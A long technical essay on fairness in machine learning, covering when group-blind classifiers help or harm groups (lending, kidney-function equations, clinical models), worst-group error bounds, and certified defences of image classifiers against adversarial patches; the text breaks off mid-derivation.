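Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, simulated the effect of different laws on the same lender. They trained models on a large public dataset of consumer loans from Home Credit, a global lender, under three regimes. One allowed the lender to collect and use gender, one allowed it to collect gender but not use it in individual decisions, and one prohibited both collection and use.

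Ovchinnikov reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias* that removing gender from the models made discrimination nearly 2.8 times as large and reduced profit by about 0.25%. The measure of discrimination compares how often the model was right when it approved a man and when it approved a woman. The ratio does not show how large the original gap was, and this gap is not the same as worst-group error.

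In his illustration, women with three years of experience and men with five are good enough for a loan, but men with three years are not. Most past borrowers are men, so a model without gender as an input learns to reject everyone with three years of experience, including the women who qualify. In the machine-learning models, removing gender also did damage by changing which features were automatically constructed and selected during training.

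Some of the tested remedies produce a final classifier that does not read gender. A lender can rebalance the training data so that women count for more, or use gender only when choosing the model's settings. Both reduced discrimination but had drawbacks. In the illustration, rebalancing leads the model to approve everyone with three years of experience, including the men who are poor risks.

The researchers also trained a second model to infer gender from the other features, with up to 91% accuracy. Using the inferred gender in place of the real attribute cut discrimination by almost 70% and raised profit by 0.15%. This is strong evidence of how much a credit file reveals about gender, but the method may not work in general. Generali Lince and colleagues report that feeding an inferred attribute into a group-aware correction generally fails to equalise predictions. Using an inferred attribute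 would also be hard to reconcile with a law against deliberately using proxies.

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence about a working lender, which the simulation can't. It audits a US online lender using the records of 79,251 personal loans made in 2019 and all the features that the lender's model used. The model did not read race or gender. If it had priced risk correctly, loans to different groups should have been about equally profitable. But the annual return was 9.1% on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men. It was 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers.

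The lender withheld its risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a blind model on the same features. The model slightly overestimated women's risk of default and underestimated Black borrowers' risk by a larger amount. The lender's actual prices followed the same pattern. Among borrowers charged the same interest rate, women defaulted less often than men, and Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers. Blind pricing therefore seems to have made loans more expensive for women and cheaper for Black borrowers, relative to their actual risk.

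A model that read race and gender corrected these errors. It would have approved 1.5 percentage points more women and 3 points fewer Black applicants, and charged Black borrowers 0.8 percentage points more interest. It ranked borrowers by risk only slightly better overall, scoring 0.667 instead of 0.665 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, so a builder who looked only at average performance would have concluded that race and gender made no difference.

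The audit had to estimate race and gender statistically, using names and, for race, addresses, because the lender could not ask for either. This weakness is hard to avoid in US lending, and Coots and colleagues think it may hide part of the racial gap. The finding about women has some support elsewhere. Chioda, Gertler and colleagues (2024), in *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History*, found that splitting a Mexican lender's model by gender made its allocation of credit fairer with little effect on its accuracy.

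### Race and kidney function

Kidney testing is a rare case in which a whole profession removed an attribute and researchers measured the results. Doctors judge how well the kidneys work by their filtration rate. Measuring it directly takes an injection and several hours, so they normally estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The standard 2009 equation multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black.

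*New creatinine and cystatin C based equations to estimate GFR* (Inker et al., 2021) compared three versions of the equation with direct measurements. The table gives the median error of each.

| Creatinine equation | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, with the race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

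Deleting the race term from the finished equation nearly doubled the error for Black patients. Refitting the equation without race did much better, and the largest error for either group barely changed, from 3.7 to 3.9. But the gap between the groups' errors more than doubled, from 3.2 to 7.5, because the new equation errs in opposite directions for the two groups. A builder concerned with the worst-off group would see little change, but one who wanted equally sick patients to be treated equally might object.

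The direction of the error also matters, because an estimate that is too high makes kidneys look healthier than they are and delays treatment. US patients who are not yet on dialysis can start to accrue waiting time for a transplant once their filtration rate falls to 20. The group-aware 2009 equation harmed Black patients here, because a patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 was given 20.9 and had to wait.

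The US transplant network required the race-free equation from July 2022, according to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*. This helped future patients but not those who had already joined the waiting list too late. A further policy, which UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* dates to 5 January 2023, backdated the waiting time of Black candidates whose listing the old equation had delayed.

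Khazanchi and colleagues examined the policy's effect on 181,314 transplant candidates. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) reports that 21,119 of them were credited with extra waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years. That is a large credit, given that the usual wait is three to five years (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Transplants for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, with no significant change for other candidates. This is good evidence that the old equation had done harm and that the repair worked, but it doesn't support leaving race out, because the repair depended on knowing which patients were Black.

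An estimate that is too low can also harm patients, since doctors reduce or withhold some drugs when the kidneys are weak. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a study by Casal and colleagues of 340 Black patients in early cancer trials. Removing the race term raised the number who would have been ineligible for a drug or needed a changed dose by 61% to 163%, depending on the drug. However, that study deleted the term from the 2009 equation, which gives the version in the table that is least accurate for Black patients. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* used the refitted 2021 equation instead and found a minimal effect on doses of and eligibility for diabetes drugs among 300 Black patients and 10,000 simulated ones.

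The best answer to date is to also measure cystatin C, a protein in the blood that is less sensitive than creatinine to muscle mass and diet. Inker and colleagues found that race-free equations using both markers were more accurate than those using creatinine alone, with smaller differences between the racial groups. Lamb, Barratt and colleagues (2026), in *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, tested the equations on 1,167 English patients. The race-free creatinine equation was within 30% of the true value for 88.0% of patients, and the combined equation for 94.9%. The combined equations were equally accurate across groups defined by age, sex and body mass index. But only 60 of the patients were Black, and Lamb and colleagues call for further research on which equation is most accurate for Black and South Asian people in England. The cystatin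 C test costs about £3.80, compared with 43p for creatinine.

### When reading the attribute makes a group worse off

Other clinical models have the same problem as the 2009 kidney equation. Suriyakumar and colleagues trained models on six clinical datasets with and without attributes such as age, sex and HIV status. The usual way to include them is a logistic regression that adds a fixed number of points for each attribute. In four of the six datasets, at least one group had a significantly higher error rate with this method than without the attributes.

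In one task, detecting sleep apnoea in 1,152 patients, adding age and sex as inputs lowered the overall error on the training data from 20.4% to 19.4%. The error fell most for women under 30, from 38.1% to 26.8%. But it rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60, and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. Adding age and sex also made predictions worse for some groups when the classifier was tested on new patients.

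They explain how this can happen with an artificial example of 101 patients. All 25 young men and all 25 old women have a disease, and none of the 24 young women or 27 old men do. A model without age or sex predicts "healthy" for everyone and makes 50 mistakes. A model that adds points for being young and points for being female can find both sick groups, but young women get both sets of points, so all 24 are falsely diagnosed. The total falls to 24 mistakes, all of them on young women, for whom the first model made none.

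A richer model could avoid this by treating each combination of attributes separately, but it would then have fewer patients to learn from in each combination. When Suriyakumar and colleagues trained a separate model for every group in an intensive-care dataset, the error rate rose by about 10 percentage points for HIV-positive patients over 30. No method of including the attributes was safe on all six datasets.

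Some of these findings are shaky. The smallest dataset has 181 patients, with a fifth set aside for testing, so each of its four groups had about nine test patients. The significance threshold was also fairly lenient, at 10%. Still, the results undermine the common assumption that more information about patients can only help them.

### When blindness helps, does nothing or harms

Leaving the attribute out does not make predictions worse if people with the same values for the other features have the same chance of the outcome, whatever their group. It also changes little if those features reveal the group and the learner can use that information.

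Blindness also does not remove prejudice from the training labels. In the admissions data, a classifier without access to gender accepted women at 71.4% of the men's rate before any correction. The artificial bias alone would have produced about 75%, so hiding gender did nothing to undo it. INSEAD Knowledge describes a similar failure at Amazon, where a hiring model discriminated against women even after names and gender were removed from CVs. A model that reads gender could learn such a bias more directly, so blindness may limit the damage. But it must be combined with better labels or a different training objective.

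Blindness is most likely to harm a group when the same features go with better outcomes for its members than for everyone else, and the others dominate the training data. Female borrowers are the clearest example. A builder can check for this by comparing predicted with actual outcomes in each group. If a blind model predicts more defaults among women than occur, women are being charged for other borrowers' risk. If it predicts too few, as it did for Black borrowers, the group gets cheaper credit, but some of its members get loans they can't repay.

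Wang, Ustun and Calmon (2019), in *Repairing without Retraining*, reweight the people in the disadvantaged group, making some combinations of features more common and others rarer, to shrink the gap between groups in a measure such as false positives as far as possible. If a gap remains, people with the same features must have different outcomes in the two groups, which is another sign that the classifier may need the attribute. The classifier may also need the attribute when no gap remains. In one of their examples, a feature raises the chance of the outcome in one group and lowers it in the other, yet reweighting removes the whole gap of 25.1 percentage points.

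Leaving the attribute out can help when the model would represent it poorly, because the formula is too crude, the group is too small to learn from, or a correction fitted on one population is too large for another. It is also attractive when a better measurement can replace the attribute, as cystatin C can replace race in estimating kidney function. Deleting the attribute from a finished model is usually a mistake, as the kidney equation shows, and the builder should refit the model without it instead.

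Where the law allows both versions, the builder can train both and compare them group by group on new cases. This takes only one extra model, but the comparison may be inconclusive for small groups. The sleep apnoea data include 48 women under 30, so a test set of one fifth would contain about ten of them. If using a sensitive attribute brings no clear gain, Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest not asking for it.

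## Choosing a guarantee, and what blindness costs the worst-off group

Anyone who trains a group-blind classifier, by choice or because the law requires it, has to decide what guarantee it should meet. A worst-group error of 10% may be excellent on one problem and poor on another, so guarantees compare the classifier's loss with a benchmark, the lowest loss that some set of rules could achieve on the same people. Two benchmarks are in use, and sometimes no group-blind classifier can meet the stronger one.

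### The shared benchmark and the per-group benchmark

Let L_g(h) be the loss of rule h in group g, which may be ordinary error or robust loss. For a hypothesis class H, the benchmarks are

per-group benchmark: OPT_g = minimum over h in H of L_g(h)

shared benchmark: OPT_max = minimum over h in H of (maximum over g of L_g(h))

The per-group benchmark can use a different rule for each group, while the shared benchmark must use one rule for everyone and is scored only on the group where that rule does worst.

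For every group g, the per-group benchmark OPT_g is at most the shared benchmark OPT_max. For any rule h in the class, the worst-group loss is at least L_g(h), which is at least OPT_g because OPT_g is the lowest loss that any rule in the class has in group g. OPT_max is the worst-group loss of one of these rules, so it is also at least OPT_g.

Ahmadi and colleagues call a predictor multi-robust if the robust loss of every group is at most OPT_max plus a small error ε. Multi-group learning requires each group g to have loss at most OPT_g plus ε. Ahmadi and colleagues leave open whether their bounds can be strengthened.

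An example from Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, shows that a shared benchmark can allow one group more error than necessary. A test score is either 0 or 1, and half of each group deserves a "yes". The score is right for 75% of the Red group and two thirds of the Blue group. Accepting everyone who scores 1 is the best rule for both groups, with errors of 25% and 33%. The harder group, Blue, therefore sets the shared benchmark at 33%. A classifier that errs on 33% of each group meets it, even though the Red group's error could have been 25% without raising the Blue group's.

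A builder can guard against this by training one extra model per group, only for comparison, and measuring how far the blind classifier's error on each group exceeds that model's error. In the test-score example, the best rule has no excess error on either group.

### One threshold for two groups

Blindness costs nothing in that example because both groups want the same rule. It becomes expensive when they want different ones.

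Suppose a feature x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in both groups. The correct answer is "yes" when x ≥ 0.4 in group A, which is 90% of the population, and when x ≥ 0.6 in group B, which is the other 10%. The hypothesis class contains every rule of the form "yes when x ≥ t".

Separate thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 make no mistakes, so the per-group benchmark is zero for both groups. A blind classifier has to use one threshold. For t between 0.4 and 0.6 it wrongly rejects the people in A between 0.4 and t, and wrongly accepts the people in B between t and 0.6:

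error in A = t − 0.4

error in B = 0.6 − t

ERM gives t = 0.4, where the average error is 2% but group B's error is 20%. The worst-group error is lowest where the two lines cross, at t = 0.5. Both groups then have an error of 10%, the shared benchmark, so the average error is also 10%.

Among 1,000 people, ERM's threshold of 0.4 makes 20 mistakes, all of them in B. A threshold of 0.5 makes 100 mistakes, 90 in A and 10 in B. Each increase of 0.01 from 0.4 to 0.5 removes one mistake in B and adds nine in A. Liang and colleagues would call a builder who chooses 0.4 Utilitarian and one who chooses 0.5 Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls. They do not argue for either. A builder who wants the lowest worst-group error has to choose 0.5, and some builders will find nine more mistakes in A too many for each one removed in B. They could stop at 0.45, for example, which gives errors of 5% in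 A and 15% in B, and 6% on average.

### A floor that no blind rule can beat

A more flexible classifier would not help in this example. Let p_A(x) and p_B(x) be the densities of groups A and B at x, and let C be the conflict region, the set of x where the two groups' correct labels differ.

A blind rule gives one answer at each x. If x is in C, that answer is wrong for A or for B, so the rule adds at least the smaller of p_A(x) and p_B(x) to the sum of the two groups' errors. Adding this up over the region gives

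error in A + error in B ≥ ∫ over C of min(p_A(x), p_B(x)) dx

The larger of two numbers is at least half their sum, and therefore

worst-group error ≥ ½ ∫ over C of min(p_A(x), p_B(x)) dx

In the example, both densities equal 1 and the conflict region runs from 0.4 to 0.6, so the floor is ½ × 0.2 = 10%. No classifier using x alone can do better, however large the model or its training set. The threshold of 0.5 reaches this floor, and flipping a coin for everyone in the conflict region also gives 10% error in each group.

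The floor is highest, at 50%, when the right answers conflict everywhere and the features have the same distribution in both groups, which makes the integral 1. It is zero when the answers never conflict. It is also zero when the groups' features never overlap, because the smaller density is then zero everywhere and a blind rule can tell the groups apart by x.

Giving the groups equal weight can understate the cost. Suppose that everyone in B lies between 0.4 and 0.6, spread evenly, so that p_B is 5 in this range. Everyone in B should then get a "no". The smaller density is still 1 and the floor is still 10%, but the best single threshold is now 0.567, with an error of 16.7% in each group. The proof also works with a weight w on group A and 1 − w on group B, because the larger of two errors is at least any weighted average of them:

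worst-group error ≥ ∫ over C of min(w p_A(x), (1 − w) p_B(x)) dx

With w = 5/6, the right-hand side is 16.7%.

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *To Split or Not to Split*, proved that this always works. They define the "benefit-of-splitting" as the best worst-group loss of a blind classifier minus the best worst-group loss of separate classifiers. It is never negative if the builder knows the true distribution. When the group and x determine the right answer, and the rules may take any form, the benefit equals the bound above at its most demanding weight. They also cover uncertain answers, using a loss that measures the distance from the true probability of a "yes". Under that loss, too, reading the attribute helps most when the groups have similar features but different right answers.

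### When the hypothesis class is to blame

A blind classifier can do much worse than the floor if its hypothesis class is too small. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one group's features follow a bell curve centred on −μ, and the correct answer is "yes" above −μ. The other group's curve is centred on μ, and the correct answer is "yes" below μ. Every threshold, facing either way, errs on at least half of one group. But a rule that answers "yes" between −μ and μ makes few mistakes if the groups are far apart. For μ = 1, its error is 2.3% in each group, which is exactly the floor. Giving the threshold classifier the group attribute would remove its worst-group error of 50%, but allowing blind rules with two thresholds would remove nearly all of it.

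The guarantee of Ahmadi and colleagues is stated in a formal model where the features determine the group, so no two groups overlap at any x and the floor for unaltered inputs is zero. If the shared benchmark is still high, the cause is the hypothesis class or the attacker. A builder whose data lack both the attribute and any good proxy for it faces the floor in addition to these two causes.

Sometimes a richer class does not help. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) analyzes a problem resembling Waterbirds, in which an unstable feature points to the right label in one group and the wrong label in the other, while a stable feature is reliable in both. The features have bell-shaped noise, and μ_s and μ_c measure the strength of the unstable and the stable feature. A single linear rule has the lowest worst-group error when it ignores the unstable feature. That error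 is Φ(−μ_c), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z.

With μ_s = 2 and μ_c = 1, this comes to 15.9%. Separate rules would err on only 1.3% of each group, because each could use the unstable feature in the right direction. But the best rule for the first group errs on 91% of the second. If both labels are equally common, a curved boundary can't improve on 15.9% either, because when the two groups get equal weight, the unstable feature has the same distribution for both labels and so carries no information about the label.

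### When a ban hurts everyone

Liang and colleagues ask when forbidding the attribute is a mistake whatever one thinks about fairness. They consider every designer who prefers an outcome where both groups have lower errors and the gap between them is smaller. The answer depends on whether the remaining inputs are group-balanced or group-skewed. They are group-balanced if each group's own best rule gives that group a lower error than the other group, and group-skewed otherwise. The two-threshold example is balanced because 0.4 favours A and 0.6 favours B. The test-score example is skewed because the best rule for the Blue group still gives the Red group a lower error.

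If the designer chooses the algorithm and may use the attribute, the worse-off group gets the lowest error that the inputs allow. Liang and colleagues also study a regulator who can ban or blur inputs while someone else chooses the most accurate algorithm. For this regulator, banning the attribute is worse under all of these preferences if and only if the other inputs are group-balanced.

Banning the attribute can also change whether other inputs should be used. When an algorithm may read group membership, excluding any other input that would affect decisions makes every such regulator worse off. Under a ban, some regulators could do better by also excluding an informative input, and Liang and colleagues give college test scores as a possible example. These results assume that the true distribution is known and allow any form of decision rule, so they do not contradict the results from the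 clinical models in which adding age and sex raised some groups' errors.

### The same thresholds under attack

Now suppose an attacker can shift x by 0.02 in either direction. The perturbation set contains x − 0.02, x and x + 0.02, so k is 3. Someone whose x is within 0.02 of the threshold can end up on the wrong side of it. The table shows the errors and robust losses in the original example, where both groups are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

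| Rule | Error in A | Error in B | Robust loss in A | Robust loss in B | Average robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds, 0.4 and 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Single threshold, 0.40 | 0% | 20% | 4% | 22% | 5.8% |
| Single threshold, 0.42 | 2% | 18% | 4% | 20% | 5.6% |
| Single threshold, 0.50 | 10% | 10% | 12% | 12% | 12% |

The threshold with the lowest average robust loss is 0.42, slightly above the ERM threshold. Group A's robust loss is 4% at every threshold from 0.38 to 0.42, so raising the threshold to 0.42 lowers group B's loss without raising A's. The lowest worst-group robust loss is 12%, at a threshold of 0.5, and this is the shared benchmark.

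The deterministic classifier of Ahmadi and colleagues takes a majority vote among many rules, so its proven bound is about twice the shared benchmark. Here the bound is 24%, ignoring small error terms. Minimising the average robust loss already gives B 20%, and even ERM on unaltered inputs gives it 22%. The method may do better than its bound, but a builder who relied on the bound alone would have gained nothing.

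Changing the numbers would not make the bound hold in this setting. Suppose the right thresholds are a distance d apart and the attacker can shift x by r, where r is at most d/2. Averaging then gives the smaller group a robust loss of d, while twice the benchmark is d + 2r.

The bound is much more useful when minimizing the average loss can leave an entire group unprotected. In the earlier case where everyone in B lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the threshold with the lowest average robust loss lets the attacker fool every member of B, so that group's robust loss is 100%. The best single threshold, 0.58, has a robust loss of 20% in each group, so the bound of twice the benchmark guarantees at most 40%. Before relying on the bound, a builder can estimate the benchmark on the training data and compare twice that estimate with the loss a plain learner achieves. If the benchmark is 50% or more, the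 bound guarantees nothing.

The 4% robust loss for the separate thresholds assumes that an attacker doesn't change group membership. If group membership can also be misreported, an attacker can make someone in A with x = 0.5 look like a member of B, and that person loses a deserved "yes". The robust loss of the separate thresholds then rises to 24% in both groups, twice that of the best blind rule. Algorithms that reach the per-group benchmark by testing membership therefore need a test that an attacker can't easily manipulate.

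### What other fairness criteria add

Much of the theory on the disadvantages of blindness limits a gap between groups rather than the worst group's error. It is still useful because it shows what a blind classifier must do when it cannot read the attribute.

Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, set the best group-aware and group-blind classifiers side by side. When the aim is to balance accuracy against equal selection rates, the rules are

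group-aware: answer "yes" if P(yes given x and g) − c > λ (m − b)

group-blind: answer "yes" if P(yes given x) − c > λ (P(group 1 given x) − b)

Here c is the cutoff without any fairness correction, usually ½, and λ is the strength of the correction. m is 1 for members of group 1 and 0 for everyone else, and b is a constant that depends on the fairness measure. The blind rule replaces m with the probability of membership, and it also has to predict the outcome without knowing the group. In the threshold example, everyone has a 10% chance of belonging to B whatever their x, so the correction can only move the cutoff by the same amount for everyone.

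Estimating membership in this way uses proxies, which Lipton and colleagues warned about. According to *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024), later work proved that blind classifiers of this kind depend on estimating membership. The mathematics otherwise differs little between blind and aware classifiers. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026), which allows more than two labels, derives both with nearly the same proof.

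#### The price of a small gap

*Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (Hou and Zhang, 2024) measures the effect of not reading group membership. Its main criterion, equality of opportunity, requires that among people who deserve a "yes", the share who get one differ between groups by at most α. As in the formulas above, the best classifier applies a correction with a multiplier λ. If the classifier reads group membership, λ stays below 1 however small α becomes, but without it, λ grows in proportion to 1/α for some distributions. A large λ magnifies estimation errors, including errors in guessing the group.

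They simulated a problem with five features and calculated the lowest possible overall error. As they tightened α from 0.20 to 0.08, the error of the best blind classifier rose from 21.7% to 26.3%, while that of the best aware classifier rose only from 15.5% to 16.1%. The gap between them therefore grew from 6.2 to 10.2 percentage points. For classifiers trained on 1,000 examples and adjusted on another 1,000, the gap grew from 8.3 to 12.9 points.

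On census records of 48,842 people, with gender as the attribute and high income as the outcome, the blind version did almost as well as the aware one. Both had an error of about 15% at every α from 0.04 to 0.10. The other 14 features, including marital status, may carry enough information about gender to make up for its absence. Lipton and colleagues found a large difference between blind and aware methods when predicting high incomes, but they were equalising selection rates, which is more demanding if the groups' incomes differ.

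These figures do not measure worst-group error, and the two criteria can rank classifiers in opposite orders. In the threshold example without an attacker, ERM's threshold of 0.4 accepts everyone in either group who deserves a "yes", so it satisfies equality of opportunity perfectly, but it also wrongly accepts 20% of B. The threshold of 0.5 halves the worst-group error but accepts only 83% of the deserving people in A, compared with all of those in B, so it would fail the test at any α below 0.167.

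#### Equal errors

Accuracy parity, which requires the same error rate in every group, is closer to worst-group error. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025) derives the best classifier under this criterion, with or without access to the sensitive attributes. Groups can be defined by several attributes at once, such as race and gender. The cutoff for each person depends on a weighted sum of their probabilities of belonging to each combination of group and true label.

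Equal error rates can still be a poor goal for a blind classifier. The test score is right for 75% of the Red group and two thirds of the Blue group. The only blind rules with exactly equal error rates ignore the score and are wrong half the time in both groups. Minimising worst-group error gives lower error rates for both groups, 25% for Red and 33% for Blue. Liang and colleagues show that when inputs are group-skewed, the gap can be narrowed beyond some point only by raising both groups' error rates.

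### Estimating the cost in advance

A builder can estimate the equal-weight floor from data. In a sample with equally many people from each group, let q(x) be the probability that someone with features x belongs to A. The best guess of that person's group is wrong with probability min(q(x), 1 − q(x)). The floor is the average of this probability over the sample, counting people outside the conflict region as zero. It is therefore the share of the sample who are in the conflict region and whose group the best guess would get wrong. In the threshold example, 20% of the sample is in the conflict region and half the guesses there are wrong, so the floor is again 10%. Better proxies for group membership lower the floor by making these guesses more accurate.

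The estimate takes three models: one that predicts the group from x, and one for each group that predicts the right answer. The conflict region is where the two group models disagree. Wang and colleagues use the same three models to compute how much blindness raises another measure, the larger of a group's false positive and false negative rates. On artificial data with 10,000 people per group, their procedure came closer to the true increase than training blind and separate classifiers and comparing them. The estimate depends on the models' accuracy, though, and a noisy model for a small group will disagree with the other group's model in places where the right answers are the same.

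When groups are small, reading the attribute can raise a group's error, as the separate intensive-care models did for HIV-positive patients over 30. The uncertainty in Wang and colleagues' bounds shrinks roughly with the square root of the smallest group's size, so halving it takes about four times as many people from that group. They also compared blind and separate classifiers on 40 public datasets and found that the effect of splitting depended on how much the groups' best rules differed and how similar their features were. But each dataset had at least 8,000 examples per group, and the "group" was the first two-valued feature in the file. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about a minority with a few hundred records.

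## Training against attacks with an ordinary learner

The method of Ahmadi and colleagues has two nested loops. The inner loop ignores groups and trains a single classifier to have low average robust loss over all examples. It needs only a learner that performs ERM on weighted data, but the perturbation set must be small enough to list. For patch attacks, the PatchCleanser defence provides such a list.

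### From countless patches to 666 pairs of masks

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) assumes the usual patch attacker, who controls one square of the image. The defender knows an upper limit on the patch's size but not its position. The defence blanks out parts of the image with square masks, placed so that at least one is sure to hide the patch.

A few masks are enough because a mask larger than the patch hides it in many positions. Suppose the image is 224 pixels wide and the patch is 32. The patch's left edge can be in 193 places. A mask 64 pixels wide at the left border hides the patch in the first 33 of these, a mask that starts 33 pixels further right hides it in the next 33, and so on. Six mask positions cover the width and six cover the height, which makes 36 masks. In general, if the patch is p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each mask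 must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide.

The defender still has to work out which masked copy to trust, since the attacker can influence every copy in which some of the patch shows. PatchCleanser does this in three steps:

1. Classify 36 copies of the image, each with one mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each copy whose label differs from the majority's and add each of the 36 masks to it in turn. If every resulting copy keeps the same label, return it.
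3. If no copy passes step 2, return the majority label from step 1.

Suppose the underlying classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, including pairs that use the same mask twice. Xiang and colleagues call this two-mask correctness, and they prove that no allowed patch can then make the defence return a wrong label. The copies can't all get the same wrong label in step 1, because at least one mask hides the patch and that copy gets the right label. A wrong label can't pass step 2, because one of the added masks hides the patch and the classifier then gives the right label. If the majority label is wrong, the copy whose first mask hides the patch passes step 2, so the defence never reaches step 3.

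The defence's robust loss against patches is therefore at most the underlying classifier's robust loss against pairs of masks. The 36 masks form 666 different pairs, so k falls from a number with thousands of digits to 666.

Xiang and colleagues tested the defence on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Their best version labelled 83.9% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 84.8% for the same type of network without a defence. Its certified robust accuracy, the share of images with two-mask correctness and therefore proven safe against any square patch covering 2% of the image, was 62.1%. The best earlier defence reached 26.0%.

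The proof covers only the attacks the defender planned for. A patch larger than the assumed limit may be too large for any mask to cover. Defending against two patches requires more masks. In a test on 500 images, 45.8% were certified against two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against one patch of 2%.

### Why ERM on the enlarged data can fail

Xiang and colleagues train a classifier on images with two masks at random places to make it classify correctly under every pair of masks. This is ERM on an enlarged dataset that contains altered versions of each example. It works in principle if some rule in the class is correct on every altered version, because ERM then finds a rule that makes no mistakes on the training data.

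On ImageNet, by contrast, the best network misclassified 37.9% of the test images under at least one pair of masks. Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* that some of these failures are unavoidable because the masks can hide the whole object.

Ahmadi and colleagues give an example of how badly ERM can do when no rule is perfect. There are n positive examples and n negative ones, each with n alterations, and the class contains every rule of the form "positive when x ≥ t". With n = 100, the data are as follows:

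| Position x | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | | The 100 original negatives |
| −0.75 | | All alterations of 99 negatives |
| 0 | One alteration of each of 99 positives | All 100 alterations of the last negative |
| 0.75 | The other 99 alterations of each of those positives, and all 100 of the last positive | |
| 1 | The 100 original positives | |

The labels overlap only at zero, where 99 alterations are positive and 100 are negative. A threshold just above zero makes 99 mistakes and one just below zero makes 100, so ERM puts the threshold above zero. But those 99 mistakes are on 99 different examples, so an attacker can fool 99 of the 200 examples, a robust loss of 49.5%. The threshold below zero makes all its mistakes on one example, so its robust loss is 0.5%.

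For general n, ERM has a robust loss of (n − 1)/2n, while the better threshold has 1/2n. ERM does worse because it minimizes the number of misclassified examples rather than the number vulnerable to attack.

The ratio between the two losses is n − 1, or k − 1, which is close to the worst possible. If the dataset holds k versions of each example, the best robust rule makes at most k mistakes on each example it leaves vulnerable. ERM makes no more mistakes in total than that rule, so it leaves at most k times as many examples vulnerable. With 666 pairs of masks, this limit is useful only if the best rule is nearly perfect.

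### Shifting weight to the alterations that work

An algorithm from Feige, Mansour and Schapire (2015), in *Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs*, avoids this failure while still using ERM. With m training examples, it works like this:

1. Give each example a total weight of 1/m, split equally among its k alterations.
2. Run ERM on the weighted alterations to obtain a rule.
3. Multiply the weight of every alteration that the rule got wrong by 1 + η, where η is a small positive number.
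4. Rescale the weights within each example so that they add up to 1/m again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are T rules. Ahmadi and colleagues then classify each new input by a majority vote among them.

Step 4 prevents weight from moving between examples. If the rules keep misclassifying only one alteration of an example, that alteration gradually gains all of the example's weight. An error on it then counts as much as errors on all k alterations, as in robust loss.

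In the example above, let η = 0.1 and scale the weights so that each example's total starts at 1, with 0.01 on each alteration. The threshold above zero has a weighted error of 0.99 and the threshold below zero has a weighted error of 1.00, so ERM again picks the one above. The weights of the 99 alterations that this threshold got wrong then grow to about 0.011 each, which raises its weighted error to 1.09.

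In the second round, ERM therefore picks the threshold below zero. This threshold misclassifies every alteration of a single example, so step 3 raises the weights of those alterations equally and step 4 cancels the increase. The weights stop changing, so ERM returns the same threshold in every later round. After three rounds, this better threshold wins the vote two to one, and the robust loss is 0.5%.

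### A game between learner and attacker

Feige and colleagues analyse the problem as a zero-sum game. The learner chooses a rule, and the attacker chooses how to alter each example. Whenever the rule is wrong, the attacker gains what the learner loses. Both players may choose at random, with any probabilities.

The weights in the algorithm are the attacker's probabilities. ERM gives the learner's best reply to them, and the attacker responds by using the successful alterations more often. If the learner then draws one of the T rules at random, the attacker can push the expected error on the training data to at most

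value of the game + 2√(ln k / T)

The value of the game is the expected error when both sides play as well as possible. It is at most OPT, the lowest robust loss of any single rule in the class, since the learner could always play the rule that achieves it.

*Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning* (2018) describes a learner that uses the algorithm in this way, with a random draw. This learner is enough if the attacker must choose one alteration before the draw, but PatchCleanser needs a classifier that is right on all pairs of masks at once.

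A rule drawn at random may not be robust. Suppose there are three rules and three alterations of every image, and each rule is fooled only by its own alteration. Each alteration fools a randomly drawn rule only a third of the time, yet all three rules have a robust loss of 100%. A majority vote of the three is right on every alteration, because two of the rules always are.

### Theorem 1 and its factor of two

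Voting can also do harm, and the guarantee has to allow for that. Theorem 1 of Ahmadi and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training examples,

robust loss of the vote ≤ 2 × OPT + ε

The number of rounds is

T = 32 ln k / ε²

and the number of training examples is of the order of

vc(H) × (ln k)² / ε⁴ × ln(ln k / ε²) + ln(1/δ) / ε²

Here ε is the excess loss that the builder accepts. The VC dimension vc(H) measures how flexible the hypothesis class is. It is the largest number of points that rules in the class can label in every possible way, which is 1 for the thresholds above. Feige and colleagues had covered only finite classes, so this part of the theorem is new.

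The factor of two comes from the vote. Let s(z) be the share of the T rules that are wrong on alteration z. The vote can be wrong on z only if at least half the rules are, that is, if s(z) ≥ ½. Therefore

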